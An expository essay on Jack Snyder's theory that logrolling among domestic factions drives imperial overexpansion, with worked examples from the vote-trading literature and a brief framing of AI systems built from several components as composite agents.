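# Logrolling among internal factions and imperial overexpansion as a model for composite AI agents

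## Why states expand past the point where it pays

A state overexpands when it keeps expanding past the point where its losses, including those from the resistance it provokes, exceed its gains. Political scientists use the term mostly for great powers, the few states strong enough to shape international politics. Their standard examples are Germany and Japan in the first half of the twentieth century. Both were advanced societies with a lot to lose, and both kept expanding until other states joined forces, defeated them and occupied them. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder tried to explain why such states harm themselves so badly by looking at groups inside the state that each wanted some part of the expansion for their own reasons.

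The idea that expansion eventually stops paying is ordinary economic reasoning. Gilpin (1981), in *Growth and Expansion*, assumed that a state keeps expanding until the marginal cost of a further step (the cost of that step alone) equals or exceeds its marginal benefit. Early steps help pay for later ones, because new territory and trade bring in resources and a larger state enjoys economies of scale. If this continued without limit, one state would by now rule the world. Since none does, Gilpin concluded that opposing forces eventually raise the costs of expansion and reduce its returns.

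Suppose a state can take five provinces in turn, worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to it, and that taking and holding them costs 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. The first three bring a net gain of 14. The fourth costs 4 more than it yields, so a state that takes it has overexpanded, though it is still 10 better off than if it had never expanded. The fifth costs 11 more than it yields, which wipes out the remaining gains and leaves the state 1 worse off than when it started.

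Snyder's later essay *Imperial Temptations* (2003) draws the line a little differently, defining an "empire" as a powerful state that uses force to extend its influence beyond the point where the costs begin to rise sharply. Costs can begin to rise sharply while the benefits of conquest still exceed them, so an empire in this sense has not necessarily overexpanded, though it probably will with its next expansion.

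### Why the returns fall

A sensible conqueror takes rich, weakly defended places first, so the remaining targets are poorer, farther away or better armed. Meanwhile, the empire costs more to administer as it grows. Conquest also leaves it with a new border to defend. Snyder points out that when the British took what is now Pakistan, the troubled frontier of their empire moved to Afghanistan, where great powers have fought costly and unsuccessful wars for two centuries. Using force can also strengthen opposition well inside the border. In 1919, troops under British command fired on a crowd at Amritsar, and the massacre radicalized an Indian opposition that had been fairly cautious.

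The other cause is balancing, the tendency of threatened states to arm or ally against an expanding one. When a state attacks one neighbor, the others see what it might do to them. The common danger gives even governments that dislike and distrust each other a reason to cooperate. The expanding state therefore meets more resistance at the fourth province than at the first, partly because of how it took the first three.

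How much balancing a state provokes depends on its methods. Otto von Bismarck unified Germany by maneuvering his opponents, where he could, into attacking first, which Snyder says kept other powers' fears low. Balancing can also be slow. The states that Napoleon and Hitler threatened had trouble forming effective coalitions, and they allied largely because each man attacked so many countries at once. Such delay is dangerous for the expander as well as its victims, because a government that has expanded several times without facing a coalition may well conclude that it never will.

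### The puzzle, and a doubt about it

A single case of overexpansion needs no special theory, because a government can honestly misjudge when conquest stops benefiting the state. Snyder found it hard to explain why, in the worst cases, states kept believing that security requires expansion despite overwhelming evidence that expansion was making them less secure. Other states did learn. Around 1900, Britain was fighting an expensive war against the Boers in South Africa while rivals challenged its navy, and it responded by settling its quarrels with France and Russia so that it could concentrate on Germany. The United States pulled back after Vietnam. A good explanation has to account for both the common tendency to overexpand and the fact that some states stop.

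The tendency to overexpand also has to be real. Snyder holds that great powers overexpand more often than they underexpand. In Wikisum's *Snyder*, an anonymous set of graduate students' notes on his book, the note-taker is skeptical and would like to see the test. The doubt is reasonable, because states that should have expanded and did not are much harder for historians to find than ruined empires. Still, not expanding does not seem to threaten a state's survival much. Rendall (2022) observes in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* that Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great-power competition and outlived stronger states that stayed in.

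### Three families of explanation

Snyder compares three kinds of answer, which place the cause in the international system, in the minds of leaders, and in politics at home.

Realists, who explain foreign policy by competition among states with no government above them, attribute expansion to outside pressure. They argue that expansion may harm a state, but standing still can harm it more when rivals are growing. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that even Hitler's and Japan's bids for regional conquest were rational gambles when their leaders made them, because a state that dominates its region is so much safer. Rendall calls this preposterous as an account of Hitler. According to the Wikisum notes, Snyder objects that realists also believe balancing by other states punishes aggression, so they can hardly recommend aggression as prudent.

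That objection seems too hasty, because leaders may know that other states tend to balance against an expanding power and still think a fair chance of ruling a continent is worth the risk. A comparison between states is stronger evidence against the realist answer. If outside pressure were the main cause of overexpansion, states in the same external position should behave alike, and Snyder's theory is partly meant to explain why they don't.

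Rendall keeps the competition between states but drops the assumption that they seek security. In his account, survival is easy today, even for states as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea, but remaining a great power is hard. The states that manage it tend to have institutions and ideologies that favor expansion, so the great powers at any given time are a biased sample. They behave as if they were maximizing influence, whether or not anybody in them intends it. This could explain why great powers as a class take more risks than safety requires, even without bargaining between factions. It is less useful for explaining why they are more belligerent in some periods than in others, and for that Rendall turns to domestic politics. He argues that elections favor politicians who share the voters' wish for security, and that authoritarian great powers lack this filter.

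Misperception theories attribute overexpansion to how leaders learn. People reduce a complicated past to a few maxims and hold on to them when circumstances change, so a leader who once succeeded by being bold will keep being bold. According to Wikisum's summary, Snyder replies that history clearly shows overexpansion fails, but leaders choose which of its lessons to remember. His later essay gives the example of American officials of Donald Rumsfeld's generation, who grew up with the lesson of Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938. By 2003 they could also draw the opposite lesson from Vietnam, but after the attacks of September 11 and a quick victory in Afghanistan, Snyder writes, the American public was more receptive to the lesson of Munich. Honest errors should make some leaders too timid and others too bold, so if most errors favor expansion, something must be pushing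 leaders in that direction.

In domestic explanations of expansion, society as a whole pays for an empire while a few groups collect the profits, so those groups have a strong reason to argue for more. Elites may also welcome expansion because it stirs up national feeling and distracts from trouble at home. Simple versions of these explanations don't show how a narrow interest gets control of a state, or why the state's leaders would go along with a policy that will eventually hurt them. Wikisum lists both gaps among Snyder's criticisms.

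Snyder answers that several interests, including branches of industry, the armed forces and government ministries, form a ruling coalition by logrolling, or trading support for one another's projects, so no single interest has to get control. They then defend all of these projects to the public as necessary for national survival, and in time many coalition members come to believe it. He compared this theory with the other two in Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States.

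### One actor or several

Realist and misperception accounts can both treat the state as one mind, which reasons well in the realist version and badly in the other. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) described this single-actor assumption, under which a nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what would follow from each option. To explain something the nation did, the analyst looks for a goal that would have made it a reasonable choice.

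Treating a state as a single decision-maker works well much of the time, and it reduces an unmanageable mass of detail to something one can think about. But it can also create puzzles. In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building an expensive missile defense while it seemed to be seeking better relations with the United States, and American commentators asked what single objective could explain both. As Allison notes, that question arises only if one has already assumed that a single decision-maker chose both policies.

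Allison illustrates the alternative with a chess game that an observer follows on a screen, seeing the moves but not the players. Anyone would at first assume that one person was moving the black pieces in order to win. Then black's rook moves in a way that helps lose black's knight and gains nothing for black, but leaves the rook as the main defender of its side of the board. After enough moves like that, the observer might suspect that several players, each with their own aims, share control of the pieces and bargain over every turn. Allison writes that government action is often the resultant of groups pulling in different directions, "an outcome distinct from what anyone intended."

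A faction is a group inside a state with its own aims and some power over what the state does. Departments in a furniture company can act in a similar way. The sales department wants to close the deal, so it promises to deliver a sofa on Tuesday. The warehouse wants full trucks, so it sends the sofa three weeks later. The accounts department wants cash, so it charges the customer on the day of the order. The customer feels cheated by the company, though nobody there planned to take the money and hold back the sofa.

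AI systems can have the same kind of structure. A component is a part of an AI system (a module, a subagent that handles one piece of a task, or one model in a team) that an observer can describe as having its own objective. A composite agent is one that outsiders deal with as one actor, though several components produce its actions.

Factions can make a state slow to act as easily as they can make it aggressive, so division alone does not explain aggression. Allison's own evidence includes a case of delay. On October 4, 1962, with good reason to suspect Soviet missiles in western Cuba, American officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over the area. The State Department pressed for less risky methods such as drones, and the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should fly, until they settled on training Air Force pilots to fly the CIA's planes. The successful flight did not take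 place until October 14, though presumably none of them wanted the photographs to come late.

An explanation of overexpansion that relies on factions also needs a reason why the factions don't bargain their way out of it. Suppose a war would bring shipbuilders 20 and cost everyone else 100. The others could pay the shipbuilders 21 to drop the idea and still come out 79 ahead. If factions could always strike such bargains and trust each other to keep them, a divided state would avoid the war just as a sensible single actor would. The bargain may fail because the people who would bear the cost are too scattered to organize, or because the shipbuilders could take the money and lobby for the war again next year.

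Seeing a state as a coalition rather than a single actor also makes a practical difference in recent cases. Between 2006 and 2008, Chinese law-enforcement ships and fishing boats began shouldering and ramming Vietnamese and Philippine vessels in the South China Sea. In *CLM Insights Interview with Susan L. Shirk* (China Leadership Monitor, 2023), Shirk, a scholar of Chinese politics, disagrees with the many experts who explain this assertiveness as the behavior of a single rising power whose gap with the West had narrowed. She had expected Hu Jintao's collective leadership, which decided by consensus, to be restrained. Using Snyder's theory, she instead found that agencies exaggerated threats to gain power and budgets, and that top leaders endorsed one another's actions.

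The first signs of overreach came before the 2008 financial crisis weakened the West, which somewhat supports Shirk's case. But China went on overreaching after Xi Jinping had concentrated power, and Shirk attributes this later overreach instead to officials who carry out his policies to excess and are afraid to report the harm. Trading between factions is therefore only one way a state can come to overexpand.

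Logrolling is the route to overexpansion that matters for composite agents, because it does not require any part to want the final result. Can parts that trade support commit the whole to aggression that none of them would choose? "None of them would choose" has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, the outcome is no part's first choice, but each part prefers it to no action. In the strong sense, every part ends up worse off than if the whole had carried out none of the projects.

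The Wikisum summary presents Snyder's theory in the weak sense, in which every member of the coalition supports expansion even where it is not that member's first preference. Snyder goes further in his opening chapter, where he writes that the elites who favored empire became trapped in the politics they had started, and that in several cases they lost their power and privileges sooner because of it. This comes close to the strong sense, but establishing that would require showing that these same groups would have fared better if nobody had expanded at all.

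## How trading support can leave every trader worse off

In a logroll, each side backs a project of the other's that it would otherwise oppose. Most research on logrolling concerns votes in legislatures. *Politics as the Art of Confined Compromise* (Boudreaux and Lee, 1997) gives the example of a congressman from the sugar-growing south of Louisiana. He wants restrictions on foreign sugar, but very few other members represent sugar growers. So he offers to vote for the mass-transit subsidies that members from Boston and Los Angeles want if they will vote for his restrictions.

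This counts as a trade only if both sides vote against their own preferences. If the Louisiana congressman liked transit subsidies anyway, his promise would give the members from Boston nothing new. Each side's vote must also be able to change the result, because a promise to support a bill that will pass regardless is worthless.

The word "logrolling" comes from American settlers, who helped each other roll felled logs off their land. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, checked several dictionaries and found that the word carried no reproach when it referred to clearing land, while the quotations about politics, from 1812 onward, were all disapproving. Politicians have good reason to hide vote trades, and Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, point out that this secrecy makes the trades hard to measure. Much of what researchers know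 about logrolling therefore comes from theory and a few laboratory experiments.

In an ordinary compromise, each side gives up part of its project. Logrolling doesn't require this, though economists who study politics often describe it as compromise. Suppose a navy wants ten battleships and a colonial ministry wants ten forts. They might compromise on five of each, but if they logroll, the state builds ten of each and taxpayers pay for all twenty.

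Bribery differs in how the buyer pays. A member who sells his vote gets money, and one project goes ahead. In a logroll the payment is a second project, which has costs of its own for people outside the deal. (Paying in money is not harmless either. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, found that a market in votes can leave a committee worse off than simple majority voting.)

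Logrolling also resembles a commons problem such as overfishing, where each boat takes more fish than is good for the fleet. But a logroller needs the other side's support, whereas a fisherman can cast his net without anyone's consent. A ban on deals could therefore, in principle, stop logrolling but not overfishing.

### When trading helps

Majority voting gives a passionate opponent and a barely interested supporter one vote each. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) argued in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, that both could gain if the opponent could offer the supporter something in exchange for his vote. Suppose Adams, Baker and Clark sit on a committee, and each wants a local project that is worth 10 to him and costs each of the others 1. If they vote sincerely, they reject all three projects by two votes to one. If they agree to support one another's projects,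 each gains 10 and loses 2, so everyone is 8 better off.

Trading support can also protect a minority. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. It might pass a national referendum with 51 percent, even if few of its supporters cared much about it. It would have no chance in Congress, because the threatened members would promise their votes on other matters to anyone who helped defeat it.

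The same chapter also has an example with a worse outcome. A hundred farmers live in a township where four or five of them depend on each local road, and everybody pays for repairs through a property tax. If they vote on one road at a time, they repair none, because most of them never use the road in question. So each farmer trades votes with fifty others. When he decides how much repair to ask for, he counts only his share of the cost of the roads he has promised to support, though he also pays for roads repaired under other farmers' deals. As a result, the township keeps every road in better condition, and at greater expense, than makes sense even to the farmers who live on it.

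These farmers spend more on repairs than a typical farmer would choose for all the roads together, which is the standard Buchanan and Tullock used to judge waste. They may still be better off than with no repairs. A farmer who refuses to make deals does worst, because he pays for the other roads and never gets his own repaired.

### The paradox of vote trading

Riker and Brams showed that trading can do more damage than this. They wanted partly to explain a failure that the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had described in a 1935 book on American tariffs. Congress had set out to protect a few deserving industries but had protected so many that the policy no longer made sense. Riker and Brams agreed that a trade benefits the two members who make it, but it may also hurt members who are not part of it. When everybody trades, every member is sometimes exposed to this harm.

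In their example, three members would pass six bills without trading, and each would gain 2. Instead, they trade votes in pairs until all six bills fail and each member gains nothing. Overexpansion involves projects that go ahead when they shouldn't, so an example in which trading passes bad bills is more useful here.

Suppose Adams, Baker and Clark vote by majority on six bills, two for each pair of them. Each person in a pair sponsors one of its two bills. If a bill passes, its sponsor gains 5, the other person in the pair loses 3 and the third person loses 2.5. Without trades, all six bills fail because only the sponsor wants each one. If Adams and Baker vote for each other's bills in their pair, both bills pass. Adams and Baker each gain 5 and lose 3, for a net gain of 2, while Clark loses 5 in total.

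Clark can recover some of his loss by trading with Baker, and Adams and Clark can then do the same with each other. Their positions change like this:

| Pairs that have traded | Adams | Baker | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adams and Baker | +2 | +2 | −5 |
| Also Baker and Clark | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| Also Adams and Clark | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Nobody made a mistake at any step, since each trade left both traders better off by 2. Foresight doesn't help much. If Adams foresees the outcome and refuses to trade, Baker and Clark can still trade with each other. Adams then ends at −5 instead of −1, while his refusal leaves Baker and Clark better off, at +2 each.

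In each trade, the traders gain 4 between them and the bystander loses 5, so the committee as a whole loses 1. After three trades it has lost 3, which the members share equally because each was a trader twice and a bystander once. If the bystander lost less than 4, the same three trades would leave everyone better off. So when members take equal turns and the stakes stay the same, universal trading hurts everyone only if a single trade takes more from the bystander than it gives the traders.

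This makes one of Riker and Brams's conclusions harder to accept as a general rule. They thought that occasional trading is probably good for society and that systematic trading causes the trouble. In an example like this one, that would be true only if the losses to bystanders grew as projects accumulated. They may well grow in imperial expansion, where each conquest can stiffen foreign resistance to the next.

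At −1, all three members would prefer to repeal the six bills and return to 0, but any two of them could then gain by trading again. An agreement to stop trading is therefore unlikely to hold in this committee unless something enforces it. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, argued that vote trading is possible only when majority preferences can form a cycle, as they do here. Later work found that members can have good reasons to trade even when a majority prefers one outcome to every alternative, so that claim was too strong.

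Buchanan and Tullock would have tried to solve this problem by changing the rules. In *Pressure Groups, Special Interests, and the Constitution*, another chapter of their book, they call it "sheer folly" to expect interest groups to restrain themselves one at a time. They were more hopeful that the groups would agree to change the rules for everyone once they had all grown tired of paying for one another's privileges.

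### The weak and strong senses, and what a veto changes

The six bills can produce an outcome that no one would choose, in either a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, everyone still prefers the outcome to no action. This happens if a bystander loses 1.5 on each bill instead of 2.5, because three rounds of trading then leave each member at +1. Adams would rather pass only his own two bills, which would bring him 10, but he still prefers +1 to nothing. If a bystander loses 2.5 per bill, each member ends at −1, so the outcome is one that no one would choose in the strong sense: no action would have been better for everyone.

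Many outcomes fall between these two senses. If only Adams and Baker trade, they gain and Clark loses 5, which is ordinary exploitation and fits neither sense. A plan can also leave everyone worse off than another available plan would, but better off than doing nothing, as the farmers' roads may. People who call a policy self-defeating often don't say which of these they mean.

The difference between the weak and strong senses matters most when each member has a veto. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock observe that a member can be sure of escaping costs imposed by others only if every decision needs his consent. An informed member with a veto never accepts a package that leaves him worse off than the status quo. Clark would therefore veto the deal between Adams and Baker, which costs him 5, and every member would veto a package of all six bills, which leaves each of them at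 −1. Going one step at a time would not help the deal's supporters, since members who approve only steps that don't hurt them can't end up worse off than they started.

A veto doesn't rule out the weak sense. When bystanders lose only 1.5 per bill, each member gains a net 1 from the package of six, so everyone approves it, including members who dislike four of the bills. Unanimous consent shows only that the members prefer the package to doing nothing, not that any of them would have designed it.

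Under unanimity, every member can still end up worse off in the strong sense if they misjudge the costs, which is especially easy when the costs arrive late. Suppose they believe that a bystander loses 1.5 per bill and discover years later that he loses 2.5. They will have voted unanimously for a package that leaves each of them at −1.

A veto is also useless against projects that a member can start alone. If each of the three could carry out his own two bills without a vote, each would gain 10 from them and lose 11 from the other four, again ending at −1. This is a commons problem, because nobody has traded anything. Commons problems and vote trading can occur together, however. If Adams expects Baker and Clark to go ahead whatever he says, refusing a joint plan no longer preserves the status quo, and he may reasonably sign a plan that is bad for him.

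Majority rule can produce the strong sense without errors or solo action, but how members group the bills matters. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2021) describes an example by the economists Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia in which three proposals each give one voter 3 and cost the other two voters 2 each. Voted on separately, each proposal fails by two votes to one. A package of all three would leave every voter at −1, so it fails unanimously. But a chairman who controls the agenda can cut each proposal in half and make three bills, each combining halves of two different proposals. Each bill gives 0.5 to the two voters whose proposals it includes and costs the third voter 2. All three bills pass by two votes to one, leaving every voter at −1.

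The voters in Câmara and Eguia's example never trade votes, because the chairman has in effect arranged the trades for them. The example also shows that a single vote on the complete program can be enough to prevent harm in the strong sense, since a majority would have rejected the program.

Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, which borrowed Riker and Brams's title, found a different paradox under a unanimity rule. Members may not find it worthwhile to make trades that would be good for the group, because the benefits go to someone who didn't trade. A group in which everyone has a veto may thus avoid ruinous projects but also fail to carry out some good ones.

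### When everyone shares the bill

The examples so far take the size of each project as fixed, but the people who want a project often decide how big it should be. *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, 1981) models a legislature in which each district gets the benefits of its own project while all districts split the cost. A representative keeps enlarging his project until the last addition is worth no more to his district than its share of the added cost. With more districts, each share is smaller, so the projects grow.

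Suppose each district wants a road whose first mile is worth 10 to it, the second 9, the third 8, and so on, and every mile costs 6. A district paying for its own road would build four miles, since a fifth would only break even, and come out 10 ahead. If two districts split all the costs, a mile costs each of them 3, so each builds seven miles and comes out 7 ahead. With six districts, a mile costs each of them 1, so each builds nine miles and breaks even. With twelve districts, each builds ten miles and loses 5.

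The same practice of paying for one another's roads therefore causes mild waste in a small group, but in a large one it leaves everyone worse off in the strong sense. The twelve districts would do better with no roads at all, and they would presumably say so if asked. But each representative decides only how long his own road should be, and his district pays a twelfth of the cost.

Weingast (1979), in *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms*, used uncertainty to explain why a legislature would let every member have a project when a bare majority could keep the money for itself. If bare majorities take everything, a member has only about an even chance of being in one, and he still pays taxes for the winners' projects when he is left out. Suppose each project is worth 12 and costs 10. Each member gains a sure 2 if everyone gets a project, but only about 1 on average if shifting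 majorities fight over the money. The argument works as long as each project is worth more than it costs. The 1981 model gives a reason to doubt this, since members who agree to fund everyone's projects may then make them too large.

### Where the trading stops

In the 1960s and 1970s, theorists disagreed about whether vote trading would settle down, since each trade changes what other members want to do next. Casella and Palfrey (2019), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, treated votes as physical ballots, each labeled with the bill it applies to. Members swap ballots whenever doing so would immediately improve the result for everyone involved in the swap. An allocation of ballots is stable when no such swap remains. They proved that some sequence of trades always leads to a stable allocation, however many voters and bills there are.

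When members trade in pairs and exchange only votes that change results, each member gives up votes on bills that matter less to him for votes on bills that matter more. In their proof, Casella and Palfrey give each member a score, which is the number of ballots he holds on each bill times how much he cares about that bill, added up over all the bills. These trades tend to raise the score, which can't rise forever because the number of ballots is limited, so the trading has to stop. Deals among larger groups can lower a member's score, and some sequences of them repeat forever, but there is always another sequence that ends.

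When members trade support in pairs, trading can stop at an outcome that leaves everyone worse off than at the start, as in Riker and Brams's example. If groups of any size can make deals, trading can't stop there, because all the members together would agree to a deal that makes them all better off. A stable outcome is then Pareto optimal, which means that no alternative makes anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

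A Pareto optimal outcome can still be very bad for one member. In Riker and Brams's original example, everyone has 2 before trading begins and 0 after all three pairs have traded. Casella and Macé point out a different path, on which two members make two deals with each other and none with the third. Trading then stops, even if all three are free to negotiate together. The two allies have 5 each, and the third member has −8. Letting larger groups bargain rules out the outcome in which everyone loses a little, but it can still leave one member with a large loss.

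Casella and Palfrey also studied farsighted traders, who judge a deal by where the whole sequence of trades will end, and the theory is less encouraging for them. In some cases these traders have no path to a stable outcome. If a majority prefers the original result to every alternative, farsighted trading can never return to it, because nobody would start a chain of trades that ends where it began. These results depend on one definition of farsightedness, and another might give better ones.

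### What people do in the laboratory

In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) tested the theory on 85 Columbia University students in committees of five. Each student began with one vote on each of two or three issues and could see how many points every member would earn from each result. Students could offer a vote on one issue for a vote on another. Before confirming a trade, the student who had made the offer saw what the outcome would be if voting took place immediately. Trading lasted two or three minutes, with ten extra seconds after each trade, and then the computer cast every vote according to its holder's preferences. The students took home an average of $36.

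At least one trade took place in 96 percent of the groups, and groups averaged between two and three trades. Trading ended at a stable allocation 76 percent of the time with two issues and 64 percent of the time with three, and in more than 80 percent of cases the group was at most one trade away from a stable allocation. The theory also predicted who would end up with more or fewer votes on an issue than they started with. In all 29 cases where it predicted a change, the average result matched the prediction.

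The trades had less effect on the final decisions than the theory predicted. In many trades, students moved votes toward the issues they cared about most, perhaps as a precaution, without changing any result. Outcomes stayed fairly close to what they would have been without trading. In one of the three setups, the theory predicted that trading would produce a result most members liked less than the original one, so the students' caution may have protected them.

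Casella and Palfrey designed this experiment to study where trading stops, not to produce losses for everyone. An older experiment bears more directly on such losses. According to Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, the political scientists Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook observed losses of the Riker and Brams kind as early as 1980, in laboratory committees whose members bargained face to face. So the paradox can happen to real people, at least in games built to allow it. How often it happens in legislatures is very hard to find out because the deals are secret.

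In all of this work, the traders can rely on the exchange because they hand over actual ballots or the theory assumes they do. Politicians usually have to trust a promise. In experiments that Casella and Macé review, the economists Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy had groups vote on a series of proposals in order, with every vote on record. Some members helped others in the hope of getting help later, but the groups approved early proposals more often than late ones. Members whose projects came up first could collect support and then fail to return it. A lack of trust can therefore limit logrolling, and partners who expect to deal with each other for years are more likely to make it work.

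Casella and Macé conclude from the theory and experiments that vote trading usually does not make a group better off, and that it reliably does so only under special assumptions. They are more optimistic about rules that let members express strong preferences without making deals. With storable votes, for example, a member can save his vote on a bridge he hardly cares about and cast two votes for the clinic he badly wants, without having to vote for anyone else's project in return.

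## Snyder's theory of cartelized coalitions

The groups in Snyder's theory, such as an army, steel firms and landowners, have no votes to trade, so they support one another in looser ways. They might pay for a campaign, tell a friendly party how to vote, or keep quiet about a plan they think is bad. They can usually rely on each other's promises of support because they deal with each other for decades.

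Snyder calls a political system cartelized if a few concentrated interest groups share power and no one represents the country as a whole. The word comes from business, where a cartel is a group of firms that agree on prices or output instead of competing. Snyder argues that cartelized states are the most likely to overexpand badly.

### From narrow interests to too many enemies

The theory starts from the observation that a few groups gain a lot from expansion while many people each pay a little for it. Suppose a colonial railway would bring 20 million marks to four steel firms and cost 40 million taxpayers one mark each, for a net loss to the country of 20 million marks. Each firm would gain 5 million marks, so it has good reason to lobby for the railway, while a taxpayer who would save only one mark has little reason to spend an evening opposing it.

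Small groups are also easier to organize. The directors of four firms can meet in one room, and they will notice if one of them isn't contributing. Some groups also control what everyone else knows. In his later essay, Snyder writes that before the First World War the German army and navy kept secret the documents that showed the flaws in their offensive plans. Civilians lacked both the information and the expertise to judge the officers' public claims.

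Snyder assumes that no interest group, steel firms included, is strong enough to rule alone, but that several are strong enough to make trouble for a government that ignores them. Each group therefore needs partners, and the easiest thing it can offer them is support for their own projects.

The groups can agree more easily on a full set of projects than on smaller versions of each. A navy that accepts half the battleships it wants bears the loss directly and immediately. If it gets all of them and tolerates the army's war plan in return, most of the extra cost falls on taxpayers, and the diplomatic damage may not appear for years.

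The state then has to carry out all of these projects at once. *Quote of the day* (2013), a post by the blogger LFC, reprints the passage in which Snyder applies this to Germany, where the landowners' grain tariffs antagonized Russia, the fleet antagonized Britain, and the army's war plan set almost all of Europe against Germany. Germany could end up with enemies on every side without any of these groups wanting that.

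Logrolling is more dangerous in foreign policy than in road repair because threatened states may balance, or ally against the state that threatens them. A township can build a second road for about what it would have cost alone, but a state that makes a second enemy may have to face both enemies together.

A state run by only three or four groups can still be wasteful, even though waste in the model of shared road costs grew with the number of districts. The districts in that model paid the whole bill between them, whereas the groups in a cartelized state pass much of it to people outside the coalition. Waste depends on how much of the total cost falls on those who decide. Nobody with power in a cartelized system has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest. An actor has such an interest when it bears most of the total costs and gains of a policy, which gives it reason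 to weigh them all.

### Why late industrialization produces cartels

In the passage that LFC reprints, Snyder argues that the political effects of late industrialization most powerfully explain German expansionism. Britain had industrialized first and slowly, while Germany built large-scale heavy industry abruptly, with money from big banks, and its firms formed cartels. This concentrated economic power in a few hands.

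The owners of this industry also could not easily move their money, and Snyder says their interests became immobile along with their investments. A mill that rolls armor plate can't switch to making shirts when the navy stops ordering ships. An investor with shares in many industries might accept lower steel tariffs because they help his other holdings, but a steelmaker has to oppose them.

German industry grew up before middle-class liberals had taken power from the landowners and the army, so the old elites were still in place when the new industrialists arrived. Landowners wanted high grain prices, while industrial exporters wanted open markets. Mass political movements appeared at the same time. The elites now needed popular support but did not want to share power, and they could win support by appealing to national danger instead.

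The political scientist Robert Kelly adds a step to Snyder's argument in Duck of Minerva's *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)* (2012). A country that industrializes late fears stronger rivals, so it wants steel, coal and weapons quickly. The state has to direct the effort, and often only the military is united enough to force such painful change on the population. On this account, heavy industry and the armed forces are close allies from the start. Kelly says that Snyder does not spell this out, so rejecting the step does not refute Snyder.

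Snyder distinguishes cartelized systems from unitary and democratic ones, and links each type to when a country industrialized:

| System | Industrialization | Who holds power | What could restrain expansion | Snyder's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartelized | Late | A few concentrated groups | Very little, since no one in power bears most of the costs | Germany, Japan |
| Unitary | Very late | A dictator or a small ruling body | The rulers' encompassing interest, if they judge the costs correctly | Soviet Union |
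| Democratic | Early | A broad electorate and many interest groups | Voters who pay the taxes and fight the wars | Britain, United States |

In Kelly's reading, a very late developer is so far behind that the state takes over industrialization completely. No independent industrialists emerge to bargain with it, and the rulers can discipline the army and the ministries. A dictator who wants to keep his country has good reason to weigh all the losses a war could bring. But nobody can overrule him if he misjudges them, so one would expect the behavior of unitary states to vary a lot from one ruler to the next.

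Early developers grew more gradually and produced fewer giant firms close to the state. They still have interest groups that trade favors, such as Louisiana's sugar growers, but these groups compete with many others and with the voters. Kelly describes cartelized states as democratic enough for interest groups to operate but not for the general public to outweigh them. In *Realist-Liberal Divide?* (2012), Snyder extends a related idea to present-day states that are partway from autocracy to democracy. Where mass politics develops before strong institutions, he expects more nationalism and conflict with other countries.

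Some states, such as China, are hard to classify. Under Mao, China looks like a very late developer with a unitary government, but Kelly counts it as a late developer because he thinks its modernization really began under Deng Xiaoping, who worked as a broker between groups. He admits that the chronology is awkward. This is also a problem for the theory, because the date of industrialization can't explain a state's form of government if analysts look at the government before choosing the date.

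### Three factions and three projects

Projects that are each reasonable can add up to an unreasonable policy. In a small example, three factions each have a project worth 10 to its sponsor and nothing to the others. If *k* projects go ahead, each faction loses *a* × *k*² to foreign resistance, where *a* measures how strongly other states resist and the square represents balancing. If *a* is 1, each faction loses 1 when one project goes ahead, 4 when two do, and 9 when all three do.

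| | One project | Two projects | Three projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sponsor, *a* = 1 | +9 | +6 | +1 |
| Each faction without a project, *a* = 1 | −1 | −4 | (none) |
| Total, *a* = 1 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Each sponsor, *a* = 1.2 | +8.8 | +5.2 | −0.8 |
| Each faction without a project, *a* = 1.2 | −1.2 | −4.8 | (none) |
| Total, *a* = 1.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 | −2.4 |

When *a* is 1, carrying out all three projects leaves each faction with a payoff of +1. Every faction prefers this to no action, but would much rather have only its own project carried out, for a payoff of 9. The factions' combined payoff is 3, compared with 8 for two projects. This is an outcome chosen by no one in the weak sense.

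If resistance is a fifth stronger, so that *a* is 1.2, each faction ends up at −0.8 after three projects. Every faction would have been better off if none had acted, which is the strong sense.

Suppose each faction can start its own project without asking anyone. With *a* at 1.2 and two projects already under way, the third faction loses 4.8 if it stays out. If it joins, it loses 10.8 but gains 10. Joining therefore leaves it 4 better off, even though its net payoff is still below zero. Starting its project would leave it 6.4 better off if one other faction had started one, and 8.8 better off if none had. So each faction does best to go ahead whatever the others do, ignoring that the third project reduces the payoff of each of the other two factions by 6.

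This trap exists only when resistance, *a*, is between about 1.11 and 2. Below that range, the three factions still come out ahead of doing nothing. Above it, the third project adds more than 10 to its own sponsor's costs, so the third faction stays out. In this respect, a state is safer when its neighbors resist very fiercely than when they resist moderately.

None of this involves trading. With separate control, the loss at *a* = 1.2 is a commons problem.

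Trading matters when the factions need each other's consent. Suppose any of the three can block any project. If *a* is 1, no faction will let another go ahead alone, since that would cost it 1. But all three will accept a package of three projects, which gives each of them +1. This trade is a logroll, and it produces overexpansion in the weak sense. If *a* is 1.2, they will refuse the package unless they underestimate the resistance.

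In Snyder's coalitions, each of the main groups is too powerful to leave out, so his theory predicts a long list of projects. If there were three factions and any two could outvote the third, two of them would probably pass only their own two projects and leave the third with the losses.

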